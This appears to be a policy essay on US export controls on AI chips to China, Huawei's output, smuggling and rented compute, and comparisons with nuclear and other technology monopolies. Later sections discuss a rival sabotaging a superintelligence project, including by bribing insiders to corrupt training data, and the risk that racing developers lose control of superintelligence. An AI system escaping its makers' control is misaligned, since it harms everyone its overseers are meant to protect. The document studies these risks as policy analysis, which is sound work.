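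Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites.

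The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule formally repeals most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips worldwide that the Trump administration had never enforced.

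### China's answer

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They were friendly but did not resolve their disputes over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Washington had curtailed remote access (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that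 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

China did not retaliate that month. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to American controls issued the same month, and suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says the extension aligned the suspension with the rest of the truce, which lasts until 10 January 2027. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

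In 2025 China used its control of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, as a chokepoint by restricting exports. The restrictions helped make the United States back down in the trade war. As part of the truce, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted ones. The suspension lasts a year, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

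Both governments may still change their minds. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Straits Times that Beijing had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned after reports linked him to an alleged Chinese spy. Huang is a prominent advocate of selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Huang's return showed Beijing that Trump still favoured such sales. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

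### Plans older than the controls

China's chip programme began before the American export controls. In June 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to catch up with the world's leading chipmakers by 2030, and that autumn it set up a national investment fund for the industry. China was then spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted sales to it and four years before it imposed controls on AI chips.

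China had an earlier warning in 2015, when the United States refused to let Intel supply new processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. The refusal delayed the machine's upgrade by about two years. China used processors of its own design instead, which gave them a customer they would not otherwise have had.

The state fund has grown with each round, but this says less about the controls than it seems to.

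| Round of the fund | Year | Money raised (billion yuan) | American controls by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2014 | 139 | Few on commercial chips |
| **Second** | 2019 | 204 | Sales to Huawei restricted |
| **Third** | 2024 | 344 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment restricted |

The second round was almost 50 per cent larger than the first, and it came before Washington had restricted AI chips. The third was about 69 per cent larger than the second, and the controls probably contributed to the increase. But the Chinese government had planned to spend heavily in any case, and these amounts cannot show how much it would have spent if relations with the United States had been friendlier.

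### Customers for Huawei

The controls had a clearer effect on demand for Chinese chips than on China's plans. Chinese AI companies had good reasons to prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy, and expected developers to keep training models on Western chips whenever they could get them. Once Chinese companies could no longer legally import the best Western chips, Huawei had customers who would put up with its software and report the faults.

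The Chinese government then began to limit imports itself. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. Hart (2026) writes in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's wish to build up its own suppliers. Some of the present shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, although it would have had much less reason to make it if Washington had never cut off supplies.

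Hart also reports official Chinese plans to invest $532 billion in computing infrastructure over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, China would probably have had much less computing power than the United States.

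### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimated its figures for Huawei and Nvidia from sales data, news reports and the supply of memory. Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips in 2025** | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| **AI chips in 2026** | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| **Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents** | 880,000 | 23 million |
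| **Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second** | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the figure is at most 6 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production, which includes companies other than Nvidia (Hudson Institute).

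Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is at least four years behind on this measure. It is more competitive on memory bandwidth. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides the same bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, although the B300 does about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. Huawei also links 384 chips into a single system, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. Using more chips makes up for some of the weakness of each one but takes more electricity, which China has in abundance.

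Memory limits Huawei's production more than logic dies do. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for the 1.5 million chips of 2026 could come from:

- Half of the chips, 750,000, use a slower and cheaper type of memory that China makes in large quantities.
- Another 430,000 use Korean HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.
- Chinese companies can supply HBM for about 240,000.
- Newly smuggled HBM supplies the remaining 80,000.

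About a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the old stockpile to run out during the year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028 would raise that figure to only about 11 per cent.

The restrictions on chipmaking machines also affect Huawei's designs. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, probably because SMIC, which now makes most of Huawei's logic dies, would make too many defective ones if they were larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report that Huawei sped up its plans for new chips in September 2026. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, when Huawei hopes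 to start stacking logic dies, which Nvidia plans to do in 2028.

### Counting chips from the air

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), of Epoch AI, estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

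Researchers bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. The number and size of these units show how much heat each building can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three appeared to be running, with moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. The researchers assumed that each building held the kinds of chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

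Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger, and the estimate could be well off. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of the American site Colossus 2. It projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI knows of two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none close to Colossus 2.

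DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. Each chip has half the processing power of an H100, so together they would provide about as much computing power as Horinger does now. They would take half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the site will probably take a while to fill.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling estimates are very uncertain because successful smuggling goes undetected. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 the most likely number. The US Justice Department later announced a case over $2.5 billion worth of chips. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said it would be the largest export control violation in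 American history, according to AEI. Prosecutions show that smuggling is a large business, but they don't show whether it is growing, because more investigators would also produce more cases.

Renting access to advanced chips has become more important to Chinese companies than smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, reports an estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year. The Institute for Progress had expected rented chips to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

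Those forecasts came before the November rule. If the United States enforces it thoroughly, China could lose access to much of that third, and no Chinese factory could quickly replace the loss. Enforcement will be difficult because a data centre's customers can hide who owns them, and the rule applies only to suppliers who know what the chips are for. The American Action Forum, which doubts how well export controls work, points out that chips still reach banned countries despite the many existing restrictions.

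### Why the models are only months behind

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings. In a late November commentary, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) puts the gap at about nine months, up from three to six. This gap is small compared with the four-year lag in China's best chips.

Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips they bought legally, smuggled or rented, so they have not had to rely on Chinese chips. They have also used distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Parekh notes that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. If he is right that the gap has widened, these measures cannot have caused most of the change, because it came before they could have had any effect.

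Nevertheless, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Switching to a new chip is easier for running a finished model than for training one, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's hardware.

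### Slower now, faster later

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that many H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. CFR also argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures, which put a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output at nearly four times Nvidia's. CFR's conclusion that Huawei cannot catch up soon does not depend on that claim.

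Critics reply that the controls created the market Huawei now relies on. Both sides can be right, because losing imports hurts immediately while a protected industry takes years to grow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China makes one unit of computing power a year and can buy ten more abroad. Its own production grows by 20 per cent a year under free trade, but by 60 per cent under a complete ban on imports, because Chinese customers then have to buy from domestic producers.

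| Year | New computing power with free trade | New computing power with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 15.2 | 68.7 |

The ban leaves China worse off in each of the first five years and better off in each year from the sixth, but China's cumulative total does not move ahead until year eight. If the ban raises growth to only 40 per cent, China's annual figure does not move ahead until year eight either, and if its purchases abroad would also have grown without the ban, this happens later still.

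The argument is therefore partly about how fast Chinese production can grow. Huawei nearly doubled its chip output between 2025 and 2026, but only by drawing down a stockpile of foreign memory. Its growth over the next two years will be a better test, because it will have to rely mostly on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The disagreement over export controls is also about when computing power will matter most. Anthropic, which sells AI models and would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten the controls now. If that is right, a five-year delay would matter a great deal, even if it made Huawei stronger in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to develop more gradually has more reason to worry about the 2030s.

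The evidence that the controls slowed China is so far stronger than the evidence that they sped it up. Chinese companies went to great trouble to smuggle and rent Nvidia chips, which they would hardly have done if Chinese chips had been good enough. There is good evidence that the controls sent customers to Huawei, but faster growth in Chinese chip production has not yet made up for the chips that China could not buy.

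### The cost to American companies

Opponents of the controls, including Huang, argue that sales to China pay for American research. The controls have reduced Nvidia's revenue, but its results show that it can bear the loss. When the United States stopped H20 sales in 2025, Nvidia's revenue from the chip fell by $4 billion in a quarter. Its total revenue from data centre chips was still $33.8 billion, 1 per cent less than in the previous quarter and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Other customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply. Nvidia's development of new chips has not visibly slowed, and the company says its latest design, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one before.

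Smaller suppliers may have suffered more. A 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. Together these suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank lending and employment fell. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the report found no sign that the suppliers had replaced their lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The report is good evidence of financial harm, but it does not show that the companies invented less.

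Huang also argues that China should keep building on American technology, because Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips are slow to switch to other chips. That argument was stronger before 2022, when Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips freely and had little reason to use Huawei's software. Washington has since allowed conditional sales of the H200, but it could withdraw that permission at any time, and few Chinese companies have ordered the chip.

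## What the cases share, and how far the nuclear comparison fits chips

The table compares nine technology monopolies. Each lead time runs from the leader's first full version to the follower's, or to the present if the follower is still behind.

| Technology (followers) | Lead time | Had the follower started before the monopoly? | Weight of espionage | Hardest bottleneck | Did a race follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
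| **Atomic and hydrogen bombs** (Soviet Union) | 4 years, then 3 | Yes | Saved perhaps 1–3 years; little for the hydrogen bomb | Fissile material | Yes |
| **Atomic bomb** (Britain, France, China) | 7, 15 and 19 years | Britain only | Little; China had Soviet help | Fissile material | No |
| **Gas centrifuge** (about 20 countries) | Unclear; nine followers by about 1970 | A few had | Little; published reports did more | Precision engineering, until the 1970s | No |
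| **Microchips** (Soviet Union) | 4–6 years in 1985, never closed | Yes | Heavy, but copies came too late | Mass production | No |
| **Dreadnought** (Germany) | 3 years | Yes, with older designs | Little | Money and turbines | It was already under way |
| **Stealth fighter** (China) | About 12 years | No | Disputed | Jet engines | Possibly |
| **Satellite navigation** (Soviet Union, EU, China) | Under 1, 21 and 25 years | Soviet Union, and China by a year | Little | Clocks, rockets and steady funding | No |
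| **EUV lithography** (China) | About 7 years so far | Yes, on a small scale | Less than recruiting engineers | Mirrors | No |
| **AI chips** (China) | About 4 years, still open | Yes | Less than smuggling and renting | High-bandwidth memory | Disputed |

Fear of a monopoly seldom started the follower's work. In five of the nine cases the follower had already begun, and in three others at least one follower had. The Chinese stealth fighter is the only clear exception. More often, the monopoly led followers to expand existing programmes, as happened with Kurchatov's laboratory after Hiroshima and Chinese lithography after the restrictions of 2019.

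A long lead time can simply mean that the follower started late. France tested its bomb almost 15 years after the United States but needed only about five years to build it. The Soviet Union quickly matched the atomic bomb and GPS, partly because it had started work before the Americans finished. An early start helped much less with microchips, which Soviet engineers began making soon after the Americans did.

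Espionage saved the most time when the stolen design stayed useful and the thief could make the parts. The atomic bomb met both conditions, although making the fissile material took years. Soviet copies of Western chips met neither very well. In other cases, followers mostly got more from published work, foreign partners, recruits or ordinary purchases than from spies.

Making the technology was nearly always harder than knowing how it worked. Secrecy therefore protected these monopolies badly, and controls on machines and materials did somewhat better. The centrifuge was an exception, because ordinary engineering firms could eventually build one and no export control could keep it from a determined government.

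Of these technologies, only the superpowers' nuclear weapons and the dreadnought clearly belonged to an arms race. In both, one side's new weapons made the other less safe. Navigation satellites and Soviet microchips did not have that effect. AI chips are harder to classify because armies can use computing power, but companies buy most of it for business.

Officials expected some of these monopolies, including those on the atomic bomb and the stealth fighter, to last longer than they did. But American officials never expected to keep the centrifuge secret for long, and ASML's monopoly has so far held up about as well as the company expected. Nine cases are too few to show how often monopolies end sooner than expected. The sample is also biased, because the followers in every case except the dreadnought include the Soviet Union or China. Their governments could start a crash programme without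 worrying about voters or shareholders.

### Amodei's comparison

In an interview at Davos on 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "crazy". Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he likened it to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons. At the time, the Trump administration was preparing to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

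The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the reasoning behind such comparisons in *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with the then head of Nvidia. Patel said he had no settled view and was arguing the other side. His reasoning was that more computing power lets a company train a better model and run more copies of it at once, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

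Patel's example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, including one 27 years old. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public so that American companies could fix their software first. Patel argued that an American company had developed this capability first partly because it had more computing power, and that selling chips to China would shorten the time defenders have to prepare.

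### Huang's case for selling

Huang dismissed the comparison with nuclear weapons as "lunacy". He argues that China already has the computing power it needs, and that the United States will lose its position in the chip market if it refuses to sell China chips.

On the first point, Huang said China has cheap energy and empty data centres, so it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He thinks China's 7-nanometre chips are about as good as Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and was used to train most current models. He said Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. He also thinks better algorithms have contributed more to AI than better hardware, and half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

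The second part depends on software being hard to move from one kind of chip to another. Huang estimates that half of all AI developers are in China, which also contributes more openly available models than any other country. If those developers work mainly on Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips. Buyers in India, the Middle East and Africa who want the models may then choose Huawei's hardware too. Huang would therefore sell to China while keeping the newest chips, and most of the supply, for American customers. He also wants Chinese and American researchers to agree on what AI must not be used for.

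The evidence is against much of the first part. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Cheap electricity cannot make up for chips that Huawei doesn't have enough memory to build. Patel also pointed out that if Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, buying them will increase China's computing power. Huang accepted this but asked, "So what?" He thought the benefit to American technology outweighed it.

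Whether China would stay dependent on American chips is harder to settle. Patel noted that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones had sold well in China without preventing Chinese companies from overtaking them, and that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang replied that changing computing platforms is much harder than changing cars. This is probably true for small companies, but large AI companies and the Chinese government can afford to switch. The government also has good reason to pay for it, because Washington could cut off sales at any time. The same worry about being cut off helped to produce BeiDou.

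ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary on the interview, mostly sides with Patel. It argues that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, so a country short of chips will fall behind in algorithms too. It gives little weight to Huang's proposed dialogue, since an understanding on hacking between Presidents Obama and Xi lasted perhaps three months. But it questions whether being first with a cyberweapon brings a lasting advantage, because defenders can isolate their networks and adapt, which weakens the case for treating a short lead as decisive.

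Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China, while Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and needs many chips itself. Huang complained that the controls sacrifice the chip industry "all for the benefit of one company", while ChinaTalk argues that Nvidia and its American rival AMD are the only commercial winners from exporting AI chips. These interests are a reason to check each man's facts, but they do not show that either is wrong.

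On 12 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned. Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, reported that analysts expected his departure to put more pressure on Chinese AI companies in the short term but thought it might speed up Chinese chip development. The first prediction is close to Amodei's view of what controls do, and the second is close to Huang's.

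### Bombs, uranium and chips

Huang later gave students at Stanford a simpler objection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people own Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, but that he would not recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. This is a good answer to a literal reading of Amodei's remark, but a weaker one to Patel, who had compared chips to enriched uranium, a material with peaceful uses that governments still do not sell freely.

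Huang called that "a lousy analogy" as well, because China can make chips itself. But many countries can enrich uranium or could learn to, and suppliers still restrict the equipment because delay is useful. The case for controls depends on how much delay they cause and on their drawbacks. Chips differ from bombs, and sometimes from uranium, in several ways that affect both.

**Chips lose their value much faster than bomb designs do,** as the Soviet copies showed. Selling an older chip therefore gives away less than selling an old bomb design would. But it can still give away a lot if the buyer's own chips are worse, and the H200 is better than anything Huawei makes.

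Huang argues that old manufacturing methods need not hold China back, because manufacturing does little to improve chips. He says Nvidia's Blackwell generation is 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper, but better transistors account for a gain of only about 75 per cent. Design and software would then account for the remaining factor of nearly 29 (50 ÷ 1.75). But this also strengthens the case for controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips goes without that design work, and its chips may be further behind than its manufacturing.

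**Quantity matters more for chips.** A single Soviet explosion ended the American nuclear monopoly, but no single chip could have a similar effect because training a leading model takes many thousands. An embargo that let through a tenth of the chips a rival wanted would be largely successful, while one that let through a tenth of the bombs would be a disaster. Smuggling is therefore weaker evidence against chip controls than it would be against nuclear ones.

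On this point Huang's reasoning is closer to the nuclear case than Patel's. He told Patel in an interview that China had already passed the "threshold" of computing power needed to do the things Patel feared, and that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. Both claims can support his conclusion only if extra computing power matters little beyond the threshold. Patel thinks every additional chip helps. AI companies keep buying as many chips as they can, which suggests that Patel is right, although a country might need far fewer for a particular cyberattack.

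**Civilian and military uses are harder to separate for chips than for nuclear technology.** Uranium for most power stations must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure its enrichment. But a data centre can use the same chips to design medicines or plan an attack. Controls on chips therefore hurt civilian users as well as military ones, and China can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold back its economy.

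Promises about military use are also hard to check. Huang says China's armed forces would avoid American chips, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips, and ChinaTalk says researchers have found Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware.

**Companies sell chips openly.** The US government ran the Manhattan Project, was its only customer and kept its results secret. Nvidia advertises its products, and its rivals can buy one and take it apart. Its shareholders, customers and suppliers have an interest in the rules, so Washington must argue about every restriction with American companies and allied governments. In this respect chips are closer to centrifuges, which governments worried about as weapons technology while companies hoped to use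 them to make reactor fuel for sale.

A second difference is that the most valuable product of AI chips is a trained model, a file that a thief can copy at almost no cost. Stolen plutonium can't be copied. But running many copies of a stolen model takes many chips, so chip controls would still limit its use.

**Nobody knows where AI development will end.** By 1945 physicists knew what a bomb was supposed to do and everyone could tell when it worked, but no comparable test would show that a company had built superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that forecast dates have since moved much closer and that a few people think general AI has already arrived. So a government cannot tell how long it needs to hold its lead, or whether a five-year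 delay would cover the decisive period or end just before it.

Chips are more like uranium than like bombs, because they are a scarce physical input that a few suppliers control. Soviet microelectronics is a closer precedent than either, because it involved technology that kept advancing, commercial suppliers and export controls coordinated among allies. But China has large electronics companies and millions of demanding customers, which the Soviet Union lacked, so it is much better placed to put foreign technology into production.

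### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for work that draws on nuclear history to give advice about AI. The 43 works in the review fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz argues that much of the research comparing AI with nuclear weapons does not depend on their being alike, in reply to critics who usually object that the two are too different to compare. Researchers can use nuclear history as a source of concepts, such as deterrence, that make it easier to say exactly how AI differs. They can also use it to warn against mistakes and to make ambitious proposals respectable, since governments in the 1940s seriously discussed putting a whole technology under international ownership.

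The failure of the Baruch Plan is the most commonly cited warning. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the United States and China agree on what a stable balance would look like.

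Many of the works propose an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of them also find serious problems with the idea, because software is harder to inspect than uranium and changes faster than an agency can write rules. Several writers would therefore track chips instead. Mauricio Baker studied how nuclear treaties are verified and concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable if verification focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. Others point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

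The review covers only works that look for lessons in nuclear history, so it cannot show how many researchers considered the comparison and found it useless. It also does not test the advice against events. Hatz acknowledges that the nuclear age is a single case, with no way to know what else might have happened, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

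### Why a bid for superintelligence might invite attack

In most of the nine cases, the follower responded to a monopoly by building its own version of the technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one country tried to build superintelligence first, its rivals would instead sabotage the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, that country could dominate its rivals, and if the makers lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to act whether or not they expect the project to work.

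They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. A rival would start with espionage and hidden sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, and finally use missiles. The target could put its computers underground, but the authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and would leave the computers open to hackers and insiders.

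They think this threat already discourages a bid for monopoly, and want to make it safer. Governments would state in advance which actions could provoke which responses. They would build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that a rival did not mistake a commercial service for a secret weapons project.

The authors also want governments to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, but mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They think the United States and China share this interest, although they also reject selling chips to anyone who can pay.

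The historical evidence for MAIM is thin. Most of the sabotage in the earlier cases went the other way, with stronger states attacking weaker ones that were trying to catch up. American bombers wrecked a German uranium plant, the CIA arranged for faulty chips to reach the Soviet Union, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's centrifuges that *Superintelligence Strategy* uses as an example, fits the same pattern. No follower in the nine cases stopped the leader by force. Cyberattacks may make this easier, since the Soviet Union had no comparable way to disable Oak Ridge from Moscow, but this is still a prediction.

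Rendall and colleagues also think a race could lead to war, but are less sure that anyone would attack early. Officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction and ignore the danger. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing another nuclear power's data centres over work that looked harmless. The risk would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority.

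War could also start by mistake. AI might help one country find another's missile submarines or defend against its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence directed them. But a government that merely feared losing its ability to retaliate might fire early in a crisis. It might also hand more nuclear decisions to machines so that it could react faster.

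The third danger of these races, after defeat and war, is that nobody controls the result. Companies and governments in a hurry have less time for safety research and more reason to accept risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials who fear defeat might tolerate a chance of losing control of more than 10 per cent. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is less than a thirty-thousandth of 10 per cent.

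### Whether a lead buys time

Some people accept these dangers and still want the United States to stay well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country two years ahead could spend one of those years making its AI safe and still finish first, but a two-week lead would leave too little time for that. The United States could also use its lead to negotiate international safety rules.

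Patel makes a smaller version of the same argument about Mythos, treating even a month's lead as time for defenders to repair software. Defenders had no equivalent against the atomic bomb, because no amount of warning would have made a city bombproof. If AI's main danger comes from attacks that defenders can prepare for, a short lead is worth more than the nuclear comparison suggests.

Some theory supports wanting a clear leader. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. But in the same model, spending more on safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages rivals to use their systems sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic lesson from the Manhattan Project. He expects the main ideas to leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and rivals to remain close behind, leaving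 the leader little time for safety at the end.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepted American rules or lost a confrontation without doing more damage than the United States could bear. American leaders would also have to use their lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt the Trump administration would do so. An American monopoly might not protect Americans either, because whoever controlled it could use it to become a dictator at home.

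The closest precedent for negotiating from a monopoly is discouraging. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it proposed international control on its own terms but got no agreement. Stalin might have refused any offer, so this failure does not prove that a monopoly is useless in negotiations. But a lead in AI would probably be smaller and harder to demonstrate, which would make it less persuasive than the bomb.

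China may also not be racing yet. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. Many of them work in the technology industry, which benefits if the government fears falling behind. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington would hardly have allowed H200 sales if it were consistently trying to win such a race. However, their evidence about China comes mainly from what its government says and does in public, and Stalin's nuclear programme shows how much a state can hide.

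Some safety technology would be worth giving to a rival even during a race. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. It did not want a Soviet officer to start a war without orders. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, suggests that simple methods will be easiest to share. Sharing more complex ones requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, which risks revealing how each side's own systems work.
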